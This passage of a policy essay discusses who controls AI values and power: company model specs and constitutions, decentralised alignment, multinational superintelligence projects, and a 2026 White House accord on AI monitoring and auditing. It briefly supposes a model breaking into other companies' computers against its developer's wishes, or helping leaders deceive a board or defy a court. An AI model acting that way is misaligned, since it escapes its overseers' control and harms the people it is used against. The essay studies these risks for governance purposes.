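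OpenAI makes a different compromise in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI prefers to protect users' autonomy and add specific red lines. For example, it promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make products such as ChatGPT less objective. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles also oppose the concentration of power in a few companies. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits.

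These rules bind the models more than the companies. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a tool for alignment that creates no legal liability for Anthropic. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that calling it a constitution obscures who has power over the AI's behaviour and who is accountable for it. Anthropic can revise the constitution and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. As MacAskill observes, only a few people in each leading company have primary responsibility for an AI's character. Those people could remove the rule against coups before attempting one.

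Making the text hard to amend would reduce that danger, but in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is obviously too early for this. He considers the document at best a second draft on extremely hard questions. A company could remain free to make most changes and still commit to notifying outsiders before it weakened the rule on seizing power. Outsiders would then need a way to check that the models in use were trained on the published text.

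### Decentralised alignment

Communities might not want a few companies to choose their AI's values. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose AI that helps people flourish according to goals that users and communities choose. Like Ostrom, they want many legitimate centres of oversight. They warn that an AI with hidden moral assumptions could push people towards a narrow set of values while claiming to help them. They want users to be able to authorise guidance and choose between systems that offer different kinds of it.

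Decentralised alignment would protect the variety among powerholders that shared advice tends to erode, but it offers less to people a community doesn't count as members. Calder's citizens could choose an AI that never mentioned the workers' suffering, and every citizen might sincerely approve. Decentralised alignment therefore needs a common minimum standard for how its users' AI treats outsiders, which again raises the question of who sets that standard.

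### Multinational projects

A shared project to build superintelligence could itself become the central authority. Forethought thinks the obvious choice would be to have the superintelligence obey the project's governing board. If the system's labour then grew to 99 percent of the economy, the board would decide what happened to the world next, including whether to give power back.

Forethought sees three promising ways to keep power divided. One country could lead while several companies inside it shared the technology under strong safeguards, a coalition of democracies could balance power among its members, or a fully global project could include rivals such as China. Forethought considers the global project extremely infeasible in today's politics, but notes that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war.

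Smaller countries have some bargaining power now because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential steps in making advanced chips. New factories take years to build, so the leader in AI couldn't quickly replace these suppliers. The smaller countries could use that time to demand seats on the board. They would lose this opportunity once the leader's own AI could build the factories.

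The leader might agree to share because the gains would be so large. Forethought argues that a guaranteed 80 percent of those gains is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of them and a 20 percent chance of nothing. This is true for someone who values each additional gain less than the last, as most politicians probably do. For a leader who values every additional gain equally, the two options are worth the same, so an offer to share would have to add something else, such as a lower risk of war.

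Past negotiations show that the order of concessions matters as much as the final division of control. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, with no veto over punishments. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

The satellite network Intelsat went better. The American company Comsat started with about 61 percent of the votes, and Forethought notes that other countries were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. The permanent agreements capped any member's share of the votes at 40 percent. But no member could have used satellites to overpower the others before the renegotiation. In a superintelligence project, members would need control over chips or enforcers from the first day to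 be sure the renegotiation would happen.

### The White House accord

The newest agreement among AI companies is much weaker than any of these designs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. The text leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later.

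Under the US AI accord, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies then met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

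These controls mainly concern whether the technology "behaves as intended", a phrase from the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They could catch a model that breaks into other companies' computers against its developer's wishes. They don't limit what a developer or a president may intend, so twenty people could rule even if everyone complied fully. Auditors could test whether a model will help its developer's chief executive deceive the board or help a head of government ignore a court, but the accord doesn't require them to.
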